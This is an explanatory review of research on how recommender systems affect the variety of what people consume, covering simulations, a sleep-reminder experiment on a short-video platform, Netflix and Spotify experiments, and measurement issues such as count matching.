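When the team held the adoption rate constant, individual diversity fell over time under every algorithm. A higher adoption rate gave users a more varied starting point but did not stop the decline. Invented figures show how this fits with the end-of-simulation comparison:

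| Adoption rate | Individual Gini, first month | Individual Gini, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Reading down the last column, users who follow more recommendations have more varied consumption. Reading across either row, everyone's consumption becomes less varied.

To find the effect of recommendations, we need to compare the same users at the same time under different adoption rates, as the last column does. In this example, recommendations make consumption more varied than it would otherwise have been, so Barlacchi and the team go too far in calling the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory". The fall in diversity over time would count against recommendations only if it were steeper when people followed more of them, and the team reports a similar trend at every rate.

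The team also reports that the fall occurred at all the adoption rates they tested, which included zero. The recommender has no influence on choices at that rate, so something else must be narrowing consumption. One candidate is the formula for independent choice, which creates its own feedback loop. Past favourites make up 40% of what users choose from, and users with concentrated consumption are drawn more strongly to popular items.

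The measure itself may add to the fall, because it is calculated over a user's whole history. Suppose a listener plays a favourite artist ten times every month and a different new artist once. The Gini coefficient is 0.41 after the first month and 0.82 after the tenth, because the favourite has accumulated 100 plays while ten other artists have one each. By this measure the listener's diversity has fallen sharply, although their habits are the same and they have heard eleven artists instead of two.

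Other simulations also suggest that people can narrow their consumption without a recommender. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, modelled users who judge unfamiliar items by their experience of similar ones, and so tend to choose items like those they already know. Recommendations reduced this narrowing but made users' consumption more alike.

The increase in individual diversity also depends on how it is measured. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) looked at genres instead of counting repeated items. Recommendations based on past consumption brought different users' average genres closer together but hardly changed the range of genres each person consumed. Recommending the most popular items *within each genre* also made users more alike, but it widened each person's range considerably. The paradox therefore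 doesn't hold for every recommender, and a platform can influence individual range by changing how it chooses what to recommend.

### From simulated users to video platforms

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. For example, Chaney and colleagues' simulated users had fixed tastes, so the results show that behaviour can converge without any change in what people like. A simulation can't show how large the effect is on YouTube, because the size depends on numbers that the researchers chose or estimated elsewhere. In the two-topic loop, raising the share of independent viewing from 40% to 50% turns a lasting 72% share into an even split.

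Amazon purchases and Last.fm plays differ from video viewing because people buy coffee and play favourite artists repeatedly but seldom rewatch a news clip. A Gini based on repeats would therefore mean little for individual videos, and researchers would have to count topics or channels instead. The adoption rate is close to 100% in a feed like TikTok's and lower on YouTube, where people also search and follow subscriptions.

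*KuaiRecV2* (2026) provides better data, with records from 124,000 users of the short-video platform Kuaishou and a pool of videos that old ones leave as new ones arrive. But it covers only 30 days, whereas the individual narrowing in Barlacchi's simulation built up over two years.

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, modelled an endless video feed in which the recommender learned from likes, watch time and what was going viral. They tracked political and social opinions, not the variety of what people watched. They found that viral content can reduce polarisation, but this isn't evidence about whether viral content is clickbait.

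Most of these simulations also leave out creators. *T-RECS* adds them to Chaney and colleagues' model and has them make more of whatever users consumed in the latest round. Each creator's output became narrower under every recommender, including the random one. Creators can therefore specialise just by responding to their audience, although they specialised more when the system recommended by popularity or by friends' choices. Creators who specialise don't necessarily become more alike, since one could settle on chess and another on cookery.

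None of these simulations includes a misleading thumbnail. In Barlacchi's, every choice enters the training data as a success, and users can't be disappointed by their choices. To simulate a clickbait cycle, researchers would have to separate what an item promises from what it delivers, let users leave early or avoid the creator afterwards, and let creators adjust their thumbnails. They would then need real data to set the strength of each response. Some other parts of the loop have been tested on real platforms. A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform found that a live recommender relearns when its users' behaviour changes, and experiments at Netflix and Spotify measured how recommendations affected the variety of what users consumed.

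## The sleep-reminder experiment on a Chinese short-video platform

A campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms provides evidence about the feedback loop from real viewers rather than simulated ones. In spring 2022 the platform promoted videos that told people to go to sleep, and people stayed up watching for longer. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign as a randomised experiment. They argue that viewers' responses to the reminders gave the recommender information about their tastes, which made the feed more engaging for weeks. The rise in viewing is well supported, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

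### One boosted video

The platform has over 400 million daily users. A typical user spends roughly 1.8 hours a day in the app. Their feed contains about 400 videos a day, and they watch around 120 of them for at least five seconds. The feed shows no thumbnails, so the experiment is evidence about the feedback loop but not about clickbait.

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly reminders that it was late, most of them under 30 seconds long. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform gave these videos a small advantage in the feeds of a random 10% of users:

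score = usual score + *b*, from 1 to 5 a.m., until the user's feed has included one reminder

The platform has not disclosed *b*. The boost made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. Each user received at most one boosted video, out of 400 recommendations in a day or about 3,200 over the eight days.

The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the treatment group and 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day. Reminders reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group, where the ordinary ranking could still select them.

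### How much viewing rose

The main results compare everyone in the treatment group with everyone in the control group, whether or not they saw a reminder. The researchers also estimated the effect on people who saw one only because of the boost:

| Change during the campaign | All assigned users | Users reached because of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app from 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
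| Total time in the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Total playing time of videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |

The estimates in the last column assume that the boost affected people only by showing them a reminder. The boost raised the share of people who saw one by 16.2 percentage points. Under that assumption, all the extra viewing came from about a sixth of the group, so their average increase was about six times the group's.

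The 92.85% figure overstates how much these people changed their habits. It is their extra late-night viewing divided by the average for all users, including the 34% of the sample who never opened the app at night during the campaign. Relative to the average for those who did, the increase is about 60%. The people reached were probably unusually heavy night users, in which case the percentage increase would be smaller still.

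Even so, 13.51% of 1.8 hours is almost 15 minutes a day, a large response to one short video. For comparison, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which changing the order of the whole feed to largely chronological cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

Two checks suggest that the random assignment worked and that the effect came through the video feed. Viewing did not change among people who never opened the app at night, and the boost, which did not apply to live streams, did not change anyone's use of them.

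The effect on late-night use also outlasted the campaign. When the researchers added up each user's viewing, the effect was 13.8% in the campaign week, 6.9% in the following week and 3.6% in the eighth week after the campaign. The effect on total use fell to between 0.8% and 1% for six weeks, then became too small to distinguish from zero. It was only marginally significant in three of those six weeks, so the evidence for a lasting rise in total use is much weaker.

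### Forced exploration

The researchers call their proposed mechanism forced exploration. Recommenders normally explore on purpose, but here a campaign with another aim had the same effect.

Suppose the recommender underestimates how much a viewer likes celebrity videos. It rarely shows them, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The boost then puts a video with a celebrity in the feed, and the viewer watches it. The platform logs the response, and its next model update raises the estimate, so the feed includes more celebrity videos. The viewer watches these too, which adds evidence of the preference after the boost ends.

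In the researchers' mathematical version, the recommender combines its old estimate with the new evidence:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × taste suggested by new data

The weight *w* is larger when the data are more informative. The feed changes only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold, which represents the burden of changing the policy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the viewer's ideal feed contains 10% celebrity videos, the old estimate is 2%, and the threshold for changing the feed is one percentage point. Ordinary viewing provides little evidence, so *w* is 0.1 and the estimate rises only to 2.8%, which is too small a change to alter the feed. If the boost raises *w* to 0.3, the estimate rises to 4.4% and the feed changes.

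The threshold is a simplification, and nobody observed one on the platform. The immediate rise in viewing is unusual for exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that on a Google short-video platform, recommending content the system is less certain about often reduces engagement at first.

### What changed in the feed

The treatment group's feeds did shift towards celebrity videos and some related subjects. The percentages in the last two columns are relative changes in each subject's share of the feed:

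| Subject | Share of control group's feed | Campaign week | Next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.3% | −1.0% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.5% | −1.8% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.8% | −1.3% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

Sport and astrology also gained share, while farming, art and military subjects lost share. Most subjects appeared more often than before because people were watching more in total, but the number of recommended videos about cars and farming fell.

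Of 38 subjects, those that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most. The researchers would expect this pattern if the recommender had updated its estimates of people's tastes. But celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% of the feed, a smaller relative increase than for games or anime. If unmet demand for celebrities drove the whole effect, that share would probably have risen more.

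These shifts also seem too small to have raised late-night use by almost 15%. The researchers suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each subject. People watched a larger fraction of what it offered in nearly all subjects, but the improvement was usually under 1.5%.

The variety of subjects in the feed as a whole did not change noticeably. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, calculated from each subject's average share, is about 0.041 for both groups, with a difference of around 0.1%. Individual feeds could still have become narrower without changing these averages, for example if one person's feed filled with games while another's filled with sport.

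The smaller changes are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The tests for feed composition count each day as a separate observation, although one person's days resemble each other. For total use during the campaign, the effect is about 13 standard errors from zero when days are counted separately, but fewer than 5 when each person's week is added together. The main finding is still clearly significant with weekly totals, but some of the feed changes of 1% or less might not be.

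The differences between users provide even weaker support. The researchers divided people into five equal groups by how much celebrity content their feeds contained before the campaign. They expected the most learning in the middle, where the recommender had some evidence of interest but was still unsure:

| Celebrity content before the campaign | Relative change in its share of the feed |
|---|---|
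| Most | −0.05% |
| Second-most | +1.13% |
| Middle | +1.71% |
| Second-least | +0.62% |
| Least | +0.62% |

The pattern matches their prediction, but none of the differences in effect between the groups is statistically significant. Their theory could also have explained a different result. If the largest change had been among people who saw the least celebrity content, the obvious explanation would have been that the recommender had wrongly classified them as uninterested in it.

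### Other reasons people might have stayed up

Late-night use remained higher for eight weeks. A favourite actor telling people to go to bed is unusual, and that novelty could explain a brief rise in viewing, but the researchers point out that interest in a new kind of video should fade.

If the reminders persuaded people to take their advice, viewing should have fallen. This may have happened among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Their late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this could be due to chance. The reminders might instead have persuaded others that watching late was enjoyable, but the researchers would expect that effect to fade too.

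A subtler possibility is that the reminders acted as advertisements for celebrities. To test this, the researchers separated what the recommender offered from how people responded:

videos played = videos recommended × fraction of recommendations played

The fraction played rose fairly evenly across subjects, and only the number recommended varied with a subject's connection to celebrities. If the reminders had made people keener on celebrities, the fraction played should have risen most for celebrity videos and related subjects. This is evidence that the reminders didn't work as advertising for particular subjects. The campaign might still have made people fonder of the app in general, although the lack of any change in live-stream viewing makes that less likely.

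They reject habit as the main explanation because repeating old viewing patterns wouldn't reorganise the feed. However, the campaign may have created a habit of staying up later. If people prefer games and anime at 2 a.m. and books or current affairs at lunchtime, more late-night viewing would shift their feeds in the observed direction. The extra viewing would then have partly caused the change in the feed, rather than the reverse. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

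The experiment also tested only sleep reminders from celebrities. It had no reminders from unknown people and no boosted celebrity videos about other subjects, so it can't show whether the celebrities, the advice or both caused the effect.

Everyone's viewing trained the same recommender, so what treated users watched could also have changed the control group's feeds, which complicates the estimates. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this kind of spillover in a test that promoted recent videos in a quarter of countries. Among the other countries, engagement with recent videos was higher in those whose viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries.

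If the same thing happened in the sleep experiment, the control group's viewing would also have risen, and the measured difference would be too small. Luo, Yao and Zhang therefore call their estimates conservative. They expect little spillover because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and each person's feed depends mostly on their own history. Such spillover wouldn't explain why the treatment group watched more.

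A more direct test of the mechanism would keep some treated users' responses to the reminders out of the training data. If their viewing rose as much as that of the other treated users, retraining on those responses couldn't be the main cause.

### Better recommendations and less sleep

If the researchers are right about the mechanism, the recommender had been failing to show people videos they would have liked, and the feedback loop corrected this once the recommender had better data. Many simulated recommenders keep repeating their early errors, but the platform's recommender could recover from them. People also chose to watch a higher fraction of the recommended videos, which is consistent with a better match between videos and viewers.

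The correction also defeated the campaign's public purpose. Someone who meant to turn off the app at 1.30 but watched until 2 would give the recommender more evidence that its choices were good. The researchers can't use their model to judge whether that person was better off, because it assumes that people watch more when videos match their tastes more closely. People can consume more of something while wishing they would stop, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the bowl of crisps. The researchers did not measure sleep or ask viewers whether they were glad they had stayed up.

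The platform earns money from advertising, virtual gifts and sales, so it benefits from longer viewing. The researchers suggest that companies could use similar campaigns deliberately to discover hidden demand. They acknowledge that this conflicts with using reminders to help people watch less.

### Why short A/B tests can miss these effects

Platforms normally judge a change like this with a short A/B test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. If the platform had stopped measuring when the sleep campaign ended, it would have missed about three-quarters of the extra late-night viewing over the nine weeks.

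Short tests usually get the direction of an effect right, but their estimates of its size can be much less accurate. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. On social media, a change in ranking may take about a month to produce half of its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, only about 30% of it will have appeared after two weeks.

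Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content, and the best-known examples involve clickbait or something close to it. Facebook removed several quality filters from the feeds of a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that the filters against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements mattered most. After one month, the group's impressions were up by around 0.4%, but after two years its overall activity was lower than other users'. A one-month test would have made filtering clickbait look bad for engagement. The loss of the clickbait filter may not be the only cause of the two-year result, because Facebook removed other filters too.

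YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which eventually raised watch time, also looked harmful at first. Sigerson and colleagues report that watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks.

A test can also mislead if it measures only the users who remain. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that clicks per active user can rise while total engagement falls. If 100 users make 10 clicks each, there are 1,000 clicks. If clickbait drives away 20 of them and the rest make 11 each, clicks per active user rise by 10% but the total falls to 880.

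Running the test for longer doesn't solve every problem, because a small test may not prompt creators or the recommender to adapt. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new thumbnail format on the gaming platform Roblox. Tests before each of its two launches showed no clear difference, yet engagement rose after both. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, and the recommender may then have promoted the ones that worked. Zheng and Zhao don't explain how they separated this gain from the effects of other changes on the platform.

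Giving each group its own training data would stop one group's behaviour from influencing the other's recommendations. But Brennan and colleagues note that a recommender with less data may perform worse, which creates a new bias.

Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the viewers, so that, for example, 5% of users saw only their own 5% of the catalogue. In the group with exploration, roughly 50% more videos found a substantial audience over three months. An ordinary A/B test would have missed this because its groups share one catalogue.

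## Netflix and Spotify experiments on the variety of what people consume

Netflix periodically tests many changes to its recommender at once through a long-term holdback, in which a small share of subscribers keep an old version while everyone else gets each improvement as engineers release it. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, used one of these tests and found that better recommendations spread viewing out slightly rather than pushing people towards the same hits. At Spotify, personalised podcast recommendations also spread listening over more shows, but they narrowed each listener's choices. These experiments measured variety, not clickbait, so they mainly bear on the worry that recommenders make people's consumption more alike.

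### Two months of improvements at Netflix

The Netflix test ran for 60 days between February and April 2025 and included 8,559,252 subscribers. The control group kept the recommender from the start of the test. The treatment group had the version that most subscribers use, which Netflix kept updating. Engineers redesigned ranking models, changed the weight of signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, built special rankers for parts of the interface, and updated the training data. They did not intend any of these changes to favour titles of a particular popularity.

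A holdback measures the combined effect of the changes, which can differ from the sum of their separate test results. Two changes may fix the same weakness, so the second adds little once the first is in place. Companies also tend to launch the changes that tested well, and some of those results were partly luck. If ten changes each seemed to raise viewing by 0.1%, a holdback might show a total rise of 0.5% instead of 1%.

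Aridor and colleagues sorted titles by how often people played them. They called the top 5% superstars, the next 45% the middle tail and the bottom half the long tail. The improvements moved both recommendations and plays from the superstars to the middle tail, and hardly changed the long tail. The shift in plays was well under one percentage point.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
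| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per subscriber | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The inverse of the HHI is the number of equally popular titles that would give the same concentration. If plays were originally as concentrated as an even split between 100 titles, a 1.2% fall in the HHI would raise that number to about 101, and a 5.7% fall would raise it to 106. Plays probably changed less than recommendations because people also search, continue series they have started, and ignore much of what Netflix suggests.

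Individual diversity seems to have risen a little too, since the number of different titles per subscriber grew faster than the number of plays. But Netflix counts every episode as a play, so this could also happen if people tried more series and dropped them sooner. Aridor and colleagues didn't report the variety of genres each person watched, so the increase in titles could also include people who watched eleven crime dramas instead of ten.

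It is less clear that people enjoyed their viewing more. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes on the first day (or to the end, for shorter ones) and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. However, the share of titles that passed the 30-minute mark fell slightly, and so did the share that got a thumbs-up. Both shares could fall even if people enjoyed their usual titles just as much, because a better recommender might persuade them to try extra ones that they find merely acceptable. Aridor and colleagues tried to separate these extra titles from replacements for old ones, but couldn't tell whether the replacements suited people better or worse.

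### How better predictions could spread viewing out

Their explanation starts from popularity bias. When a recommender can't predict what someone would like, it recommends something popular. A better recommender needs less data to find a good match, so it defaults to popular items less often.

In their model there are three titles, and each viewer has a favourite among them. The recommender shows one title. If it recognises the viewer's favourite, it shows that, and otherwise it shows the hit. For the moderately popular title,

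share of recommendations = *p* × *q*

where *p* is the share of viewers who like it best and *q* is the chance that the recommender recognises one of them. Here is an example with 100 viewers and invented numbers:

| | Viewers who like it best | Chance of recognising them, old → new | Recommendations, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 60 | 100% → 100% | 84 → 80.8 |
| Moderately popular title | 30 | 50% → 60% | 15 → 18 |
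| Obscure title | 10 | 10% → 12% | 1 → 1.2 |

The HHI of recommendations falls from 0.73 to 0.69. The moderately popular title gains most because it has many fans whom the old recommender missed. The old recommender already served the hit's fans well, and the obscure title has few fans. Total viewing also rises in the model, because some people who would have turned down the hit will watch their favourite once they see it.

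The experiment fits this account but doesn't distinguish it from other explanations. The model assumes that improvements help the middle tail most, and Aridor and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only over an intermediate range of recommender quality. A young platform with little data might be outside that range. Netflix also changed how it weighted viewers' actions, which could have moved recommendations away from hits for other reasons. A sharper test would check whether the titles that gained were those whose audiences the old system had predicted badly.

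### What the Netflix test leaves out

All six authors worked at Netflix during the project. The random assignment and large sample make the measured changes credible, but the findings are convenient for the company. The paper covers only one of the holdbacks that Netflix periodically runs, so we don't know whether the others would show the same pattern.

The control group already had a sophisticated personalised recommender, so the test can't show whether Netflix's recommendations concentrate viewing compared with having none.

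Netflix also chooses its own catalogue, so outside creators can't fill it with clickbait as they can on YouTube. Both groups shared that catalogue, as in an ordinary A/B test, so the comparison leaves out any effect on what studios make. Aridor and colleagues expect similar results for music, books and social media wherever popular items already reach the right people and moderately popular ones generate enough data. On an open platform, though, a recommender that becomes better at matching moderately popular videos to viewers could also do so for moderately popular clickbait.

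### Netflix compared with older recommenders

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates what would happen under quite different recommendation systems, using a statistical model built from the viewing of two million American Netflix subscribers. The model uses each person's history to predict what they will watch, and adds a boost for any title that Netflix recommends to them. The team, mostly Netflix employees, checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users. Netflix promoted a different category in each group, such as films or unscripted shows. The predicted gains and losses had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones.

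They then simulated replacing the current recommender with three others. One picked titles at random, another showed everyone the most popular titles, and the third used matrix factorisation, a personalised method of the kind Netflix used around 2015.

| Replacement | Change in the chance of watching anything that day | Change in concentration (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
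| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

These figures mean that viewing under Netflix's current recommender is 30% less concentrated than it would be under a list of hits, and about 3% more concentrated than under random recommendations. Whether the recommender appears to increase or reduce variety therefore depends on the comparison. Matrix factorisation personalises recommendations but concentrates viewing almost as much as the list of hits, so personalisation alone doesn't guarantee collective diversity. Random recommendations reduce concentration very little, presumably because people find the hits anyway.

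These results are simulated, based on the assumption that people would trust random suggestions as much as they trust the current ones. The matrix factorisation system was also basic and untuned, so a well-tuned one might have done better. If the 4% figure is about right, the 0.21% rise in days with a play measured by the holdback means two months of work added about a twentieth of what Netflix had gained since 2015.

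Zielnicki and colleagues also estimated how much of the extra viewing of recommended titles came from the recommendations themselves. They compared people who were recommended a title with an average user who wasn't. Of the difference in viewing, 51.3% arose because the recommender picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% was the boost that a recommendation would give with any user, and 41.9% arose because the people it picked responded more strongly to the recommendation. Attributing the whole difference to the recommendation would therefore overstate its effect by about a factor of two.

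### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared personalised recommendations with a list of popular items. The experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and included 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group saw podcasts that a neural network chose using each person's music listening and demographic details. The row disappeared once a user had played or followed a podcast.

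| Outcome | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| Users who played at least one podcast | +36.33% |
| Variety of categories per listener (entropy) | −11.51% |
| Difference between listeners' mixes of categories | +5.96% |
| Concentration across the top 1,000 podcasts (Gini) | 0.692 → 0.642 |

Collective diversity rose on both of the last two measures, because listeners differed more from one another and their streams were spread more evenly over podcasts. Individual diversity fell. Holtz and colleagues measured it with Shannon entropy:

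entropy = −(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + *s*₂ ln *s*₂ + …)

where each *s* is the share of a person's listening in one of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is 0 if someone listens to a single category and 0.69 if they split their time equally between two.

This is the reverse of the "diversity paradox" in simulations, where recommendations made each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied. A list of hits may include a comedy, a news programme and a crime series, so a control user who tries several will have a varied mix that is similar to everyone else's. A personalised list may offer one person ten comedies and another ten sports shows.

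The fall in individual diversity is less certain than the other results, partly because it comes from comparing different kinds of listener. Personalisation drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing, and their tastes may be narrower. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the fall among people who would have listened under either system, and found it was 11.29%, almost the same as before. However, they had to infer who these people were from their age, gender and account age. The estimate assumes that people drawn in by personalisation would have the same outcomes as people with the same three characteristics who would have listened anyway.

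The category labels create another problem. Podcast makers choose their own, and about two-thirds of podcasts have only one. Spotify's data divides a stream equally between all the labels on a show, so playing one podcast with four labels gives an entropy of 1.39, while playing one with a single label gives 0. The people personalisation drew in played only 1.5 podcasts on average, so the number of labels per show could affect their entropy a lot. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from people playing shows with fewer labels.

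Personalisation also affected what people played outside the home screen. Streams from the home screen rose by 55.75%, and streams from elsewhere, such as search and saved shows, rose by 10.47%. Listeners' choices elsewhere were slightly less varied. The recommendations may have started to change people's tastes, but the same pattern could also occur if people found podcasts on the home screen and returned to them through their libraries.

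Most of the effects shrank quickly after the test, which counts against a lasting change in taste. But Spotify briefly removed the row afterwards, and in late May gave the personalised version to everyone, including the control group. We would expect the groups to become more alike from then on, whether or not the first two weeks had changed anyone's taste.

Spotify may have a commercial reason to care about variety. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier Spotify data in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety itself keeps people subscribed, a recommender that raises listening for two weeks by narrowing it could lose Spotify money later. But the link may also exist because people who love music both listen more widely and stay longer.

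### Earlier evidence from shops, films and news

Well before these experiments, researchers disagreed about whether recommenders would lead people from hits to niche products or reinforce the hits through popularity bias. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a mathematical model and simulations to show that both sides could be partly right, because recommendations could lead each person to new products while leading everyone to the same ones.

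Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested this on the Canadian website of a large retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, a tenth of visitors saw products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item. Another tenth saw products also bought by people who had bought the item, and the control group saw no such recommendations. The experiment covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products.

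Purchases became more concentrated under both kinds of recommendation, especially the one based on past purchases. With that version, the most popular type of product made up 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% in the control group, and the share of the top five types rose from 10% to 14.5%. Shoppers who bought several things combined more types of product, but they tended to choose the same combinations as one another. The variety of purchases across all shoppers therefore fell, while the effect on the variety each shopper bought was unclear.

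Niche products still sold more than they would have without recommendations. As an invented example, suppose recommendations raise niche products' sales from 100 to 110 and popular products' sales from 900 to 1,100. The niche share falls from 10% to 9.1%, even though the makers of niche products have gained customers. A measure of concentration would reflect only the fall in share.

In *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) followed users of the film-rating site MovieLens and found that the site's recommendations became slightly less varied over time. People who watched the recommended films gave higher ratings than people who ignored the recommendations, and the variety of what they watched narrowed less. The Amazon and Last.fm simulations produced a similar pattern. But the MovieLens users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have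 differed in curiosity from the start.

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019) describes an experiment on a large German news site. At each visit, the site randomly assigned the visitor a homepage arranged by either a human editor or an algorithm. According to Holtz and colleagues, personalisation reduced the diversity of what each visitor read, including in parts of the site that were not personalised.

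### Deliberately varied feeds

All of these recommenders were built to increase sales, clicks or viewing, and any change in variety was a side effect. Some platforms have tried changing variety on purpose. *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment of this kind on a digital platform. Aridor and colleagues cite it for the point that a recommender can diversify its suggestions without choosing titles that people want to watch, so they checked that total viewing at Netflix had risen along with the shift to the middle tail.

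*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one of the world's largest video platforms withheld some very popular creators from the feeds of a random group of users. Those users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos. Perhaps people feel more able to make a video when the ones they see are less polished. A platform that looked only at watch time would have rejected the change and missed the increase in uploads.

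Kim and Lee (2026) tested topic variety on a much smaller scale in *WATCHLENS*. They built a short-video site with 1,000 popular videos in five categories and asked 30 university students to use it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The home feed always drew equally on all five categories. For two days, the suggestions beside each video came from the same category as that video, and for the other two they came from all five. Half the students had the varied suggestions first.

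| Median per student | Varied suggestions | Similar suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each video | 34.0 seconds | 44.8 seconds |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |
| Watch time per session | 700 seconds | 1,079 seconds |

Students watched 54% longer per session with similar suggestions than with varied ones. After a video, they went straight to another suggested one 73% of the time with similar suggestions and 66% with varied ones. Otherwise they mostly returned to the home feed, and they left the site at about the same rate under both systems.

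A result like this would lead an engagement-driven platform to narrow its suggestions. But the students had agreed to use the site every day, so Kim and Lee couldn't test whether narrow suggestions would eventually bore students into leaving. Some of the extra watch time may also have replaced time spent choosing from the home feed. The varied version was crude too, since about four in five of its suggestions had nothing to do with the category the student had just chosen. A less extreme mix might lose much less watch time. Kim and Lee didn't ask the students which version they preferred.

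### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to contradict one another partly because they compared recommenders with different things:

| Experiment | Comparison | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Slightly older personalised system | More titles, genres unknown | Slightly higher |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Popular podcasts | Lower | Higher |
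| Lee and Hosanagar, retailer | No recommendations | Unclear | Lower |

A list of hits directs everyone to the same few items, so almost any personalized recommendations will appear to increase collective diversity by comparison. Spotify's recommendations might still have concentrated listening compared with an app that recommended nothing. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang and Ji, 2025) used a different baseline, comparing an algorithm with friends' sharing in an experiment on over 2.1 million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Friends exposed people to more novel content, but people engaged with novel content much more when the algorithm supplied it.

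Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the retailer's partly because they measured categories while earlier work measured sales. That could help explain the results for individuals, but it doesn't explain the collective results. Spotify's listening also became less concentrated when Holtz and colleagues counted individual podcasts, and the retailer's sales became more concentrated whether Lee and Hosanagar counted products or types of product. The difference in baseline is a more likely reason for the collective results.

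Recommenders have also improved. The retailer used a standard open-source system that matched products by who had viewed or bought them. Zielnicki and colleagues' simulation suggests that older methods concentrate consumption much more than Netflix's current one. The findings from 2013 may therefore not apply to a large platform today, though they may still apply to a small one with little data. The experiments can't isolate the effect of the technology, because shopping differs from choosing a film in many other ways.

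None of the three experiments lasted long enough, or separated the groups' data cleanly enough, to measure a full feedback loop. Spotify fixed its recommendations before the test began, so they couldn't respond to what people played. The retailer updated its system every three days, but used data from the whole website, where 80% of visitors were in the control group. Netflix's test lasted 60 days, while the individual narrowing in the Amazon and Last.fm simulations built up over two years.

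### People who consume more look more varied

A difference in how much people consume can also look like a difference in variety. Suppose a viewer likes ten subjects equally and picks one at random for each video. After five videos, they will have seen about four subjects on average. After 20 videos, they will have seen almost nine. The HHI of their viewing also falls:

expected HHI = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ number of videos

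This value falls from 0.28 after five videos to 0.145 after 20, even though the viewer's taste stays the same. A new recommender that made people watch four times as much would therefore seem to have made them more adventurous.

The problem was severe in the Spotify experiment. Someone who played no podcasts had an entropy of 0, so when Holtz and colleagues included everyone, personalisation raised average individual diversity by 21.16%. Among people who had played at least one podcast, average diversity was 11.51% lower with personalisation. At the retailer, most buyers bought a single item, which always gives the most concentrated result possible, so there was little chance of detecting a change in individual diversity.

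Researchers can correct for this with count matching, which compares equal numbers of items. To compare a person who watched 20 videos with one who watched five, they repeatedly draw five of the 20 at random, calculate the diversity of each draw and average the results. In the example above, the average for the heavier viewer would again be about 0.28.

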